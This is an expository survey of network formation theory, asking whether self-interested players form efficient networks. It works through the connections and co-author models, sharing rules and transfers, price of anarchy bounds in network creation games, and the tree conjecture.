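# Do Selfish Players Build Efficient Networks? Theory, Experiments and Observed Networks

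## The question, the terms and how efficiency is measured

Network formation is the study of networks whose members choose their own connections. Friends who pass on news of job openings form such a network, and so do firms in research alliances and countries with free-trade agreements. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) contrasts these cases with networks that a single decision-maker designs, such as an airline's routes. Economists built the first formal models in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and computer scientists later added their own.

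The central question is whether people who choose their own connections for their own benefit form the network that serves the group best, and how much the group loses when they do not. An airline can judge each route by what it does for the airline's whole network. Someone deciding whether to keep in touch with a former colleague, however, considers their own time and benefit, and leaves out the friend of a friend who might hear of a job through that connection.

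### Two links that go wrong

Three people, A, B and C, each gain 2 for every other person they can reach, directly or through someone else. A link costs 5, and one of the two people it connects must pay the whole price. Suppose A and B are already linked and C has no links. A link between B and C would be worth 4 to C, who could then reach both of the others, 2 to B, and 2 to A, who has no say in whether it is built. The group would gain 8 for a price of 5, but neither B nor C buys the link because each would gain less than 5 from it.

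At this price, nobody in the group would buy a link, including the one that A and B started with. The three would stay apart and earn nothing, although two links joining them all would give a total of 12 − 10 = 2. Letting people split the cost of a link helps only partly. If A and B were already linked, B and C could pay 1.5 and 3.5 for their link and both come out ahead. But A and B would not buy the first link, because it costs 5 and brings the two of them only 4 in total.

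The opposite failure occurs when players form a link that benefits them but makes the group as a whole worse off. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) gives an example with researchers who write papers together. Each researcher has one unit of time and divides it equally among projects. If researcher *i* has *nᵢ* projects and a co-author *j* has *nⱼ*, then *i* earns 1/*nᵢ* + 1/*nⱼ* + 1/(*nᵢnⱼ*) from their joint project, where the last term is the synergy from working together.

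Four researchers working in two separate pairs earn 3 each, or 12 in all. If one researcher from each pair starts a project with one from the other pair, those two each earn 2 from the old project and 1.25 from the new one. Their earnings rise to 3.25, so both want the new project. Their old partners, who now get half of a collaborator's time, fall from 3 to 2, and the group's total drops to 10.5. The loss comes from the attention that the new project takes away from the old partners, since the link itself has no price.

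A link can bring gains or losses to players who did not decide on it. Economists call these externalities. The 2 that A would have gained from the link between B and C is a positive externality, and the loss to each old partner is a negative one.

### Players, links and shapes

A player is a person, firm or machine that chooses its own links. In drawings of networks, players are points and links are lines between them. A player's payoff is what it gets out of the network minus what it pays for its links. The price of a link is *c* in the economic models and α in many of the computer science models. The distance between two players is the number of links on the shortest route between them, or infinite if no route exists.

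In the three-person example, players cared only about whom they could reach. In many models distance also matters, either because benefits shrink with it, as in Jackson and Wolinsky's 1996 connections model, or because it adds to a player's costs, as in the total-distance game. A player's total cost in that game is the cost of its links plus the sum of its distances to everyone else.

A few network shapes come up often. In a star, one player, the centre, is linked to all the others, who have no other links. In a wheel, the links form a single closed ring through all players. A tree is any connected network without closed loops, so removing any link splits it. Stars and lines are both trees. With six players, a star and a line each use five links, the fewest that can connect everyone, but the greatest distance between two players is two in the star and five in the line. A wheel uses six links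 and has a greatest distance of three. The complete network, with a link between every pair, has fifteen links.

### What counts as efficient

An efficient network has the highest total payoff over all players or, in models that count only costs, the lowest total cost. At least one always exists, since a finite group can form only finitely many networks.

This standard ignores how the players divide the total. *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) gives an example with five players in which the complete network is worth 10, or 2 each. If the players instead form a fully linked group of three, worth 9, and a separate pair, worth 2, the total rises to 11, so this network is efficient. But if each group shares its value equally, the three earn 3 each and the two in the pair earn 1 each, half of what they would earn in the complete network.

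Economists therefore also use a weaker standard, Pareto efficiency. A network is Pareto efficient if no other network would make some player better off without making another worse off. In a second example of Jackson's, three players in a line earn 2, 4 and 2, and would earn 3 each in the complete network. The line is Pareto efficient because the middle player would lose from the change, but its total payoff is 8, compared with 9 for the complete network. The highest total is the natural target when winners can compensate losers. When they cannot, calling a network inefficient means only that its total could be larger, and some players may have good reason to prefer it.

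### Who has to agree to a link

Models differ in how links form. Under one rule, a single player buys a link without anyone's permission, as when citing a paper or linking to a website. Under the other, both players must agree, as in a friendship or a trading partnership, but either can end the link alone. Each rule has its own definition of a stable network.

Where one player decides, the standard notion is Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Each player's choice is then a best response, meaning the best available given the others' current choices. The equilibrium is strict if any player who changed only its own choice would be worse off, so no player is indifferent between its choice and an alternative.

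In *Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (Bala and Goyal, 1996), each player holds a piece of information and can buy links to other players. A link gives the buyer everything the other player knows, including what that player gets through links of its own, but no information flows back to that player. Suppose each piece of information is worth 1, counting one's own, and a link costs 0.5.

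| Network of three players | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 | Total | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buys links to 2 and 3; 3 buys a link to 1; 2 buys nothing | 2, 1, 2.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Star: 1 buys links to 2 and 3; each of them buys a link to 1 | 2, 2.5, 2.5 | 7 | Yes, but not strict |
| Wheel: 1 buys a link to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 7.5 | Yes, strict |

In the top row, player 2 can raise its payoff from 1 to 2.5 by buying a link to player 1, which produces the star. No player can do better by changing its links in the star, but player 2 could switch its link from player 1 to player 3, still hear everything and earn the same payoff. The star is therefore a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. The wheel is strict because any change lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. It is also the efficient network, letting everyone hear everything with three links instead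 of the star's four. Requiring strictness often rules out inefficient equilibria in this way. *Formation of Circular Directed Networks with Shared Link Costs* (2026) studies a related model in which every strict Nash equilibrium is both efficient and Pareto optimal.

Nash equilibrium works badly when a link needs both players' consent. Suppose each player names the players they want to link with, and a link forms when two players name each other. If nobody names anybody, no player can form a link alone, so the empty network is always an equilibrium, however valuable the missing links are.

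Jackson and Wolinsky proposed pairwise stability instead. A network is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- no player would gain by cutting one of its links;
- for every missing link, if one of the two players would gain by adding it, the other would lose.

The two pairs of researchers fail the second condition, because two researchers from different pairs both gain by starting a joint project. The only pairwise stable network for the four is the complete one, in which everyone works with everyone else. Each researcher then earns about 2.33, less than in pairs.

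Pairwise stability remains a standard tool. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026) applies it to networks whose players are divided into cells, with two players linked exactly when they are in different cells. Such a network is stable only if the link price is high enough that two players in the same cell do not want a link and low enough that no player cuts a link to another cell.

Pairwise stability is a weak test, though. It considers only one link and at most two players at a time, so a network can pass even if a player would gain by dropping several links together or a larger group would gain by reorganising. Jackson treats it as necessary but not sufficient for a network to last. For some sets of payoffs, no network is pairwise stable.

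Externalities systematically affect whether stable networks have too few or too many links. In *Under-connected and Over-connected Networks*, Buechel and Hellmann (2009) prove that cutting links cannot raise the total payoff of a pairwise stable network if no link hurts a third party and a link is worth no more to a player who already has many than to one who has few. If such a network is inefficient, it lacks links or has them in the wrong places. With negative externalities, stable networks tend to have too many links. The corresponding theorem assumes that linked players can pay each other, and it states that adding links cannot raise the total payoff of a stable network.

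### Worst and best equilibria

A game often has many stable networks. In the information game above, with links that cost less than a piece of information is worth, Bala and Goyal counted 5 equilibrium networks for three players, 58 for four, 1,069 for five and more than 20,000 for six.

*The Expected Number of Pairwise Stable Networks* (Herings, Predtetchinski and Seel, 2026) calculates how many networks are pairwise stable when each player's payoff from each network is drawn at random. Three players can form eight networks, of which 1.25 are stable on average. The empty network is stable with probability 46% and the complete network with probability under 4%, because a player can cut a link alone but needs the other player's agreement to add one. As the group grows, the number of stable networks increases without limit, while their share of all possible networks falls to zero. This suggests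 that predicting only that players will end up in a stable network usually leaves many outcomes possible, although real payoffs are not drawn at random.

Measured efficiency depends on which stable network one compares with the efficient one. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost of the efficient network. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, and neither ratio can be below 1.

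Suppose four firms each need a connection between the same two cities. One cable costs 4 and another costs 12, and the firms using a cable split its cost equally. This game has two equilibria. If all four use the cheap cable, each pays 1, and a firm that switched would pay 12. If all four use the expensive cable, each pays 3, and a firm that switched would pay 4. No split between the cables is an equilibrium, because firms on the expensive one would gain by switching. The total cost is 4 in the first equilibrium, which is the lowest possible, and 12 in the second, so the price of stability is 4/4 = 1 and the price of anarchy is 12/4 = 3.

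In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) use the same design with *k* players and cables costing 1 and *k*, which raises the price of anarchy to *k*. The bad equilibrium depends on indifference, since a player pays 1 whether they stay on the expensive cable or switch to the other. They regard the price of anarchy as the better measure when nothing coordinates the players, and the price of stability as the better one when a designer can propose a network but cannot stop anyone from leaving it.

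Both ratios suit models that count only costs. When payoffs include benefits, a ratio may not work, as in the three-person example, where the stable network has a total payoff of 0 and the best network has a total payoff of 2. Comparing the totals directly is simpler in such cases.

### Three questions and the evidence for each

"Do selfish players build efficient networks?" thus contains three questions. Is the efficient network stable, meaning that players who had it would keep it? How inefficient can a stable network be? And do players who start from a different network reach a good one?

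The cable example shows why the answers can differ. The efficient outcome is stable and the worst stable outcome costs three times as much, but we can't predict from either fact where four real firms would end up. If they start on the expensive cable, no firm will switch by itself. Jackson reports a sharper case, from the economist Alison Watts, in which a star is efficient and stable, yet the chance that players reach it by adding and cutting links one at a time approaches zero as the group grows.

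Proofs are strongest on the first two questions because a proof can cover every network that a model allows, whereas observation cannot establish a worst case. For example, *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, 2026) shows that no constant bounds the price of anarchy in the farthest-player game, where a player pays for its links plus its distance to the most distant player. The construction sets the link price at exactly 1, and its equilibria are not strict. The result leaves open whether players would ever arrive at such a network or stay there. Proofs can also address the third question, but only after someone assumes a rule for how players revise their links.

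Laboratory experiments observe real people instead of relying on that assumption. The experimenter sets the payoffs, and so knows which network is efficient and which are stable, and can observe every step participants take. Experiments can also test how far ahead people think, which matters because both Nash equilibrium and pairwise stability ignore how others might react to a change. Jackson cites experiments by Pantz and Ziegelmeyer that found little forward-looking behaviour, even in settings designed to bring it out. However, this control makes the setting artificial, because the experimenter chooses the stakes, the group and the time allowed.

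In observed networks, the stakes are real and there may be thousands of players, but the researcher does not know the payoffs. The researcher has to estimate what each link was worth and work out a better network to compare with the actual one, and the measured efficiency loss depends on both steps. Some statistical methods infer the payoffs by assuming that the observed network is pairwise stable, so the same data cannot then be used to test whether the players reached a stable network.

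## Theory of links that need both players' consent

When a link needs both players' consent, players may abandon an efficient network even if they start with it. The standard example is the connections model of Jackson and Wolinsky, in which people benefit from their friends, friends of friends and so on, but have to maintain only their own friendships.

### The connections model

A link is worth δ to each of the two players it joins, where δ lies between 0 and 1. A player two links away is worth δ², a player three links away is worth δ³, and a player out of reach is worth nothing. Both players pay *c* for their link, so it costs 2*c* in all. If *d*(*i*,*j*) is the distance between players *i* and *j*, then

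payoff of *i* = Σ δ^*d*(*i*,*j*) − *c* × (number of *i*'s links),

where the sum runs over all the other players.

If *c* is below δ − δ², every pair should have a link, because adding a missing link would give each of the two players a benefit of at least δ − δ², which exceeds its cost. When *c* is above δ − δ², the star keeps everyone close with the fewest links. Connecting *n* players takes at least *n* − 1 links, and the star uses exactly that many while keeping every unlinked pair only two links apart. Its total payoff is (*n* − 1)(2δ − 2*c*) + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)δ², where the first term comes from the linked pairs and the second from the unlinked pairs. This total is positive when *c* is below δ + (*n* − 2)δ²/2. When *c* is above that threshold, the group does best with no links.

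| Link price *c* | Range for five players, δ = 0.5 | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below δ − δ² | Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete only |
| Between δ − δ² and δ | 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, often with others |
| Between δ and δ + (*n* − 2)δ²/2 | 0.5 to 0.875 | Star | Empty, sometimes with others, but never the star |
| Above δ + (*n* − 2)δ²/2 | Above 0.875 | Empty | Empty only |

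At the lowest and highest link costs, the players' choices match what is best for the group. In the second row, the efficient network is stable, but players may settle on a worse one. With four players, δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, a line is stable because a link between its two ends would bring each of them a benefit of only 0.375, which is less than the cost of 0.4. The line's total payoff is 1.85, compared with 2.1 for the star.

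In the third row, the efficient network itself is unstable. Once *c* exceeds δ, nobody will keep a link to a player who has no other links, because that link brings a benefit of only δ. In a stable network, every player who has any links must therefore have at least two. The outer players of a star have one each, so the star is unstable. Since only the star or the empty network can be efficient when *c* exceeds δ, any stable network that has links is inefficient.

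With five players, δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6, each outer player in the star gets 0.5 from the centre and 0.25 from each of the other three, and pays 0.6, which leaves 0.65. The centre gets 4 × 0.5 and pays 4 × 0.6, so it loses 0.4. The group's total is 2.2, the highest possible, but the centre gains 0.1 from each link it cuts. Cutting the first link lowers the total to 0.9, and the centre has reason to keep cutting until no links remain.

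The empty network is the only pairwise stable one at these numbers, although all five players would be better off in a wheel, where each would earn 0.3 instead of nothing. The wheel is not stable because a player who cuts one of their two links gives up benefits of 0.5625 but saves 0.6. Jackson gives a similar case with four players, who would all be better off in a line than in the empty network, which is again the only stable one.

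In larger groups, the star is efficient but unstable over a wider range of link costs. The centre starts cutting links when the link cost *c* exceeds δ, regardless of the number of players, but the highest cost at which the star is efficient rises with group size. With δ = 0.5, that cost is 0.875 for five players and 6.5 for fifty.

### Co-authors with too many projects

In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model, players instead form too many links. Suppose four researchers work in two separate pairs. If one member of each pair starts a joint project with the other, both gain, but their old partners lose more.

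Working in separate pairs is efficient for any even number of researchers. Each person's unit of time counts once in their own earnings and once in their co-authors' earnings, however they divide it. These two contributions add up to 2 per researcher in every network where everyone has a co-author. Only the synergy term depends on who works with whom. It adds 1 per researcher if everyone has exactly one project, and less otherwise.

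Stable networks instead consist of one or more groups in which everyone works with everyone else, and if there are several groups, their sizes are very unequal. For example, six researchers can settle into a group of four, who earn 2.33 each, and a pair, who earn 3 each. The four would like to work with the pair, but a member of the pair who accepted would drop from 3 to 2.875 because the new co-author is so busy. Total earnings are 15.3, compared with 18 for three pairs. A network in which all six work together is also stable, and its total is 13.2.

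The researchers in this model can lose only part of the possible payoff, whereas the five players in the connections model lost all of it. Everyone in a stable network has at least one co-author, so the researchers always earn more than 2 per head out of a possible 3.

The prediction of large groups also depends on players changing one link at a time. Two members of a large group would both gain by dropping every project except the one they share. Jackson and Wolinsky point out that if pairs can do this, the co-author model has no stable network.

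### Why no sharing rule always works

So far each player has kept whatever its position in the network earned. Perhaps a better way of dividing the total would make efficient networks stable. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no division can guarantee this if it meets two conditions:

- Anonymity: a player's share depends on its position and on what the various networks would be worth, but not on who the player is.
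- Component balance: each separate part of the network divides exactly what it produces, so no value passes between unconnected groups.

The second condition applies when the value of one part does not depend on how the other parts are arranged. The theorem states that, with three or more players, for any rule that meets both conditions there is some assignment of values to networks under which no efficient network is pairwise stable.

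The proof needs only three players. Suppose one link produces a total value of 1, two links produce 1.1 and three links produce 1, so the efficient network is a line. By anonymity and component balance, two players with a single link between them get 0.5 each, and the three players in the complete network get a third each. The middle player in the line must get at least 0.5, or it would cut one link and get 0.5 in the remaining pair. That leaves at most 0.6 for the two end players, or 0.3 each. Both therefore prefer the complete network, so they link to each other, and the total falls from 1.1 to 1. The same argument works whenever the second link adds less than 1/6.

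Component balance matters more than anonymity here. Without it, a rule could split the total equally among all players. Each player would then gain only when the total rose, so every efficient network would be stable. But this rule pays people who have no links and produce nothing, and Jackson notes that a group receiving less than it produces could do better by seceding.

Giving up anonymity can sometimes make an efficient network stable. Jackson reports a rule by Dutta and Mutuswami that does this while respecting component balance, provided that every network with links has a positive value. The rule treats players anonymously in the stable network, but not in all the networks they might move to. However, Jackson and Wolinsky had already proved a version of their theorem that does not require anonymity. In that version, two players who add a link can pay each other, and under this stricter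 test of stability the conflict with efficiency remains.

Jackson also shows that a rule that meets both conditions can make an efficient network stable if networks of the same shape have the same value and some efficient network gives everyone in it at least two links. The difficulty comes from players who have only one link, like those at the ends of the line or the outer players of a star.

The theorem allows efficient outcomes in particular settings, such as a model of trade by Corominas-Bosch that Jackson reviews. Each seller has one item, each buyer values an item at 1, and only linked players can trade. A buyer and seller who depend on each other split the gain equally, but if two buyers compete for one seller, the price rises to 1 and the buyers get nothing. Since no player keeps a costly link that earns nothing, the stable networks consist of separate buyer–seller pairs and are exactly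 the efficient ones if a link costs each side less than 0.5.

This good result does not hold in a related model by Kranton and Minehart, where buyers value the item differently and bid for it. Suppose there is one seller, a link costs each side 0.04, and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best number of buyers is three, which gives a total payoff of 0.51 after link costs. A fourth buyer expects to gain 0.05 from bidding, and the seller's expected price rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Both gains exceed 0.04, so both sides want the link. But the total payoff falls to 0.48, because most of what the seller and the fourth buyer gain comes from the other three buyers.

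### Payments between players

The impossibility theorem concerns fixed rules for dividing value, but players who negotiate their own payments have more freedom. In the five-player star, for example, the centre loses 0.1 on each link and each outer player earns 0.65, so an outer player could pay the centre to keep their link.

Bloch and Jackson study such deals in *The Formation of Networks with Transfers among Players* (2004). Each player states how much it offers or demands for each of its possible links, and a link forms if the offers cover the demands. If every outer player pays the centre 0.21, all five earn 0.44 and nobody wants to change anything. Bloch and Jackson prove that such payments can sustain an efficient network at any link price in the connections model.

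Payments between players do not help them form the first link, however. The first link between two unconnected players brings them a total benefit of 1 and costs them 1.2, so no payment between the two can make it worthwhile for both. The empty network therefore remains stable.

Payments can even make an efficient network unstable. Jackson and Wolinsky consider three players in a line who bargain so that both players on a link gain equally from it. With δ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, the line is efficient and, without payments, stable. Bargaining lets the middle player charge each end 0.083 for connecting it to the other, which leaves the ends with 0.367 each. If the ends link directly, they avoid the charge and earn 0.4 each, but the group's total falls from 1.3 to 1.2.

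Paying one's neighbours works well in a star because everyone's indirect benefits pass through the centre. In other networks, the player who benefits may have no link to the player who needs paying. Bloch and Jackson give an example with three players in a line, where player 1 gains 2, player 2 gains nothing and player 3 loses 1. All other networks are worth nothing. Player 3 would need a payment of 1 to keep its link to player 2, but player 2 has no reason to pay. The line can survive if player 1 can subsidise the link between players 2 and 3.

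Even without externalities, simple payments can fail to sustain an efficient network because a player can cut several links at once. In another of their examples, player 1 earns 2 with one link and 1 with two, while players 2 and 3 each lose 2 with one link and break even with two. The complete network is efficient. Player 1 would keep both links only if paid at least 1 for each, but players 2 and 3 earn nothing in the complete network and would rather cut all their links than pay. Making payments conditional on the whole network solves this problem, because a player who cuts one link can then lose payments on another.

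If links harm outsiders, players may need to pay others not to link. Suppose two of four players have a link and earn 3 each, but all four would earn 1 each if the other two also linked. The first pair could pay the others 1.5 each not to link, and everyone would be better off than with two links.

Bloch and Jackson prove that if players can make all these kinds of payment, any efficient network can be stable. This remedy is demanding because a fully conditional contract has to specify payments for every possible network, and five players can form 1,024 of them. The result also doesn't guarantee efficiency, since worse networks may be stable under the same rules.

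In a model published by Currarini and Morelli in 2000, players settle how to divide the gains as they form the network. As Bloch and Jackson describe it, players move in turn, and each announces which links it would accept and the total payoff it demands. The largest network that can meet the demands then forms. The outcome is efficient if separate parts of the network do not affect each other and the payoffs meet some further conditions, partly because each player can demand what it adds to the group. Bloch and Jackson object that this result depends on the game ending after a fixed number of moves, without the chance to renegotiate that real players usually have.

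### Splitting the price of a link

A simpler remedy is to let the two players agree on how to divide the price of their link. *Efficiency and stability in the connections model with heterogeneous nodes* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2021) shows that the star is then stable at every price for which it is efficient, if all players are equally valuable to one another. In the five-player example, a link costs 1.2 in total. An outer player gains 1.25 from its link to the centre, including the value of reaching the three other outer players, so it could pay the whole price itself. As with direct payments, the empty network is also stable, because the first link is worth a total of only 1 to the two players who form it, less than its price.

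With players of unequal value, the efficient network may lie between a star and a complete network, with the most valuable players having the most links. Letting linked players split the price does not always preserve this network. Olaizola and Valenciano describe three players worth 10 each, all linked to one another, and a fourth of little value linked to just one of them. Let the fourth be worth 0.8, with δ = 0.2 and a total price of 3 per link. The fourth player's link brings it 2.8 and its neighbour 0.16, a total of 2.96, which is just short of the price. The other two players gain 0.032 each, enough to make the link worthwhile for the group, but they do not share its cost. The loss is tiny, but it arises for the same reason as the larger ones, because some of the players who benefit have no part in the deal.

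### When to expect too few links or too many

The sign of the externalities helps to predict how stable networks differ from efficient ones. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2022) shows that the sign also helps to determine the shape of stable networks when players choose both how much effort to make and whom to link with.

Buechel and Hellmann call a network over-connected if removing some of its links, without adding any, would raise the total payoff, and under-connected if adding links, without removing any, would raise it.

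Their theorem for positive externalities, which rules out over-connected networks, has a short proof. Suppose that no link in a network ever hurts a third party and that no player would gain by cutting one or more of its own links. If some links are removed, a player gains nothing from losing its own links, or it would have cut them already, and gains nothing from the loss of links between others, because those never hurt it. No player is better off, so the total payoff cannot rise.

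Under pairwise stability, players consider cutting only one link at a time, so the theorem needs concavity, the assumption that a link is worth no more to a player who already has many links than to one who has few. Under concavity, a player who cannot gain from one cut cannot gain from several. The connections model meets this condition, so its stable networks never contain surplus links. For the same reason, no network with links is stable in the last row of the table.

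By this definition, a network can have too few links even when it has more than the efficient network. Jackson and Wolinsky describe a stable network of 16 players with δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, in which chains of players join four corners as in a tetrahedron. They call it over-connected because it has 18 links and the efficient star has 15. The total payoff is about 140 in the tetrahedron and about 167 in the star. By Buechel and Hellmann's definition, the tetrahedron has too few links, because removing links cannot raise the total payoff but adding a certain link would raise it by about 1.26. Each of the two players who had to pay for that link would lose 0.17.

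The theorem for negative externalities rules out under-connected networks when no player ever gains from a link between two others. It too requires concavity, and it assumes that linked players can pay each other. Without such payments, a player might refuse a link that would slightly lower its own payoff but greatly raise the other player's, and the group could then have too few links despite the negative externalities.

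Buechel and Hellmann apply this theorem to a model of patent races by Goyal and Joshi, where research partnerships speed up a firm's work and reduce its rivals' chances of winning. A firm with *dᵢ* partnerships earns *dᵢ*/(ρ + *D*) − *c* × *dᵢ*, where *D* is the sum of all firms' partnerships and ρ measures how heavily firms discount the future. With four firms, ρ = 1 and *c* = 0.1, a single partnership is efficient, and the two partners earn 0.233 each. The other two firms then form their own partnership because it earns them 0.1 each. This lowers the first two firms' earnings to 0.1 each and the total from 0.467 to 0.4.

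Some inefficient networks have neither too many links nor too few. For example, the stable line of four players is worth 1.85, and adding or removing links lowers the total, so a planner who could only encourage links or only discourage them could not improve it. To reach the star, worth 2.1, a player at one end of the line would have to replace their link with one to the other middle player.

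## Theory of links bought to shorten distances to everyone

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, whose operators each decide where to connect. In *On a Network Creation Game*, Fabrikant, Luthra and colleagues (2003) asked how much efficiency a network built this way loses without a central planner. Their model, the total-distance game, differs from the connections model in two ways. A player can buy a link without the other player's consent, and each extra step between two players is equally bad for them, whereas in the connections model an extra step matters less the farther apart they already are.

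### The game and its efficient network

Each of *n* players can buy links to any of the others at a price of α per link. Only the buyer pays, but everyone can use the link, in both directions. Each player tries to minimise

cost of *i* = α × (number of links *i* buys) + Σ *d*(*i*,*j*),

where the sum runs over all the other players. A player who cannot reach everyone has an infinite cost, so every equilibrium network is connected.

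To find the efficient network, take any connected network with *m* links. A linked pair adds 2 to the total, because each of the two players counts a distance of 1. An unlinked pair adds at least 4. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

total cost ≥ α*m* + 2*m* + 4[*n*(*n* − 1)/2 − *m*] = 2*n*(*n* − 1) + (α − 2)*m*,

and the two sides are equal if no two players are more than two steps apart. When α is below 2, every extra link lowers the total, so the complete network is efficient. When α is above 2, the group wants as few links as possible while keeping everyone within two steps. The star does both, at a total cost of (*n* − 1)(2*n* + α − 2).

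The star is also an equilibrium whenever α is at least 1. Suppose the centre buys all the links. If it dropped one, it would lose contact with a player. An outer player could buy a link to another outer player, but this would cost α and shorten only one distance, from 2 to 1. When α is above 2, the efficient network is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1.

Below a price of 1, players also choose what is best for the group, since any missing link is worth buying and only the complete network is an equilibrium. The exception is a price between 1 and 2, where the complete network is still efficient, but a player who drops a link saves α and loses only 1, ignoring the other player's loss of 1. Fabrikant and colleagues show that the star is the worst equilibrium in this range and costs at most 4/3 as much as the complete network.

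In the connections model, the centre of a star dropped its links once they cost more than the outer players were worth to it. Here it never does so, because losing its connection to even one player carries an infinite penalty. Fabrikant and colleagues called this "perfect blackmail" and suggested a large but finite penalty as an extension. The infinite penalty matters less if the outer players buy the links, since each then pays for a single link that connects it to everyone.

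### Ten players at a price of 3

The Petersen graph is a network of ten players with three links each. Any two players are at most two steps apart, and no closed loop has fewer than five links. The table compares it with the star and the complete network at α = 3.

| Network | Links | Cost of links | Sum of distances | Total cost | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 27 | 162 | 189 | Yes |
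| Petersen graph | 15 | 45 | 150 | 195 | Yes |
| Complete | 45 | 135 | 90 | 225 | No |

No player in the Petersen graph gains from adding a link, which would cost 3 and reduce the player's total distance by 1. Dropping a link saves 3 but adds 5 to that total, because the player at the other end is then four steps away instead of one, and that player's two other contacts are three steps away instead of two.

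The most tempting change is for a player who has bought two links to replace both with a single link to someone two steps away. This raises the player's total distance from 15 to 19 and saves the price of one link, α, so the player gains only if α is above 4. The Petersen graph is therefore an equilibrium at prices from 1 to 4, as long as nobody buys more than two of its links. Fabrikant and colleagues give the same upper limit.

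They also describe this equilibrium as transient, meaning that players can drift out of it through changes that cost them nothing, until someone can gain by changing links. For example, a player who has bought two links can move both to other players and still pay the same. The players could therefore settle in the Petersen graph but might not stay there, and it would cost them only 3% more than the star.

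### Limiting the loss by limiting the distances

The first general bound on how bad an equilibrium can be in a larger group was of order √α. Its proof starts from the fact that players who are far apart would want a link.

Suppose two players are *d* steps apart. If one bought a link to the other, it would be *d* − 1 steps closer to that player, *d* − 3 steps closer to the next player back along the route, *d* − 5 steps closer to the one after that, and so on. These savings add up to about *d*²/4. In an equilibrium they can't exceed the link price α, so *d* is at most about 2√α. If α is 100, no two players are more than 20 steps apart, however large the group.

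The players might still waste money on links. Fabrikant and colleagues ruled this out by showing that an equilibrium leaves out many possible links for every one it contains. A later argument by Susanne Albers and co-authors is simpler. Pick any player as the root, and for every other player mark one shortest route to the root, so that the marked links form a tree. Each player could keep only the marked links that it has bought and add one link to the root. It would then be at most one step further from everyone than the root is. In an equilibrium nobody can gain from this change, so nobody's cost is higher than it would be afterwards. Summing over all players gives

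total cost ≤ 2α(*n* − 1) + *nD* + (*n* − 1)²,

where *D* is the sum of the root's distances to everyone.

Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2012), in *The Price of Anarchy in Network Creation Games*, divide this by the cost of the star and find that, for α of at least 2, an equilibrium costs at most *h* + 1 times as much as the star, where *h* is the distance from the root to the furthest player. An equilibrium in which the players are close together is therefore reasonably efficient, even if some links are wasteful, and most later proofs work by limiting distances.

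Since *h* is at most about 2√α, the loss is at most of order √α, a bound that does not depend on the size of the group if the price is fixed. But a link becomes more useful as the group grows, since moving one step closer to everyone is worth *n* − 1. Theorists therefore let the price rise with *n* and ask whether the loss stays below some fixed number. The √α bound does not answer this question. With 1,000 players and a price of 1,000, it allows an equilibrium to cost 64 times as much as the star.

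### Expensive links and trees

When a link's price exceeds *n*², every equilibrium is a tree, because no player will pay for a link that closes a loop. Dropping such a link disconnects nobody and lengthens each of the buyer's distances by less than *n*, which adds up to less than *n*² in total. This limits the inefficiency, because an equilibrium tree costs at most five times as much as the star.

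The proof uses the fact that every tree has a centre, a player whose removal leaves no piece with more than half the players. Consider a player *d* steps from the centre. At least *n*/2 players lie outside its piece, and it reaches all of them through the centre. A link to the centre would bring it *d* − 1 steps closer to each of these players. Since it has not bought that link, α ≥ (*d* − 1)*n*/2, so *d* is at most 1 + 2α/*n*. Any two players are then at most 2 + 4α/*n* steps apart, and the total cost is at most

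α(*n* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)(2 + 4α/*n*) = (*n* − 1)(5α + 2*n*).

The star's total cost is (*n* − 1)(α + 2*n* − 2). In the tree, the part that depends on α is five times as large and the rest is about the same, so the ratio of the tree's cost to the star's can't exceed 5.

Some trees cost almost three times as much as the star. In an example by Fabrikant and colleagues, one player buys links to *k* others, each of them buys links to *k* more, and so on for *d* levels. The price of a link is (*d* − 1)*n*. Nobody can drop a link without losing contact with part of the group, and each link already leads to the best place in its branch. A new link would bring its buyer at most *d* − 1 steps closer to the others on average, which is not worth the price. When *k* is large, almost everyone is on the bottom level and most pairs are 2*d* steps apart. The tree then costs about (3*d* − 1)/(*d* + 1) times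 as much as the star. This ratio is 1.67 for two levels, 2.64 for ten, and close to 3 for very many.

When links are expensive, the worst equilibrium network has a total cost between three and five times that of the best possible network. Davide Bilò and Pascal Lenzner have since lowered the upper bound.

### The tree conjecture

Fabrikant and colleagues suspected that loops disappear at much lower prices than *n*². They simulated the game by starting from random networks and letting each player in turn choose its best set of links until nobody wanted to change. Such a process is not guaranteed to stop, but theirs did, and for prices above 2 they saw only trees, most often stars. They also tried to construct equilibria with loops by hand and found only the Petersen graph. They therefore conjectured that, above some fixed price that doesn't depend on the number of players, all equilibria except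 transient ones are trees. If so, the factor of 5 would apply at every price above that threshold.

Albers and co-authors disproved this in 2006 by constructing non-transient equilibria with loops for arbitrarily large groups. Later, Akaki Mamageishvili and co-authors found an equilibrium with loops at a link price α of *n* − 3, so no threshold much below *n* can work. The conjecture is now that every equilibrium is a tree if α is above *n*.

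Researchers have approached that threshold from above. Albers and co-authors proved that all equilibria are trees for α above 12*n* log *n*. Mihalák and Schlegel proved the first threshold proportional to *n*, 273*n*, though it is lower than the earlier one only for groups of more than about four million. Mamageishvili and co-authors reached 65*n*. Àlvarez and Messegué (2018) recount these steps in *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture*, along with their own threshold of 17*n* and Bilò and Lenzner's 4*n* − 13. Dippel and Vetta then lowered the threshold to 3*n* − 3 and, in *One n Remains to Settle the Tree Conjecture* (2023), to 2*n*. The question remains open only for prices between *n* and 2*n*.

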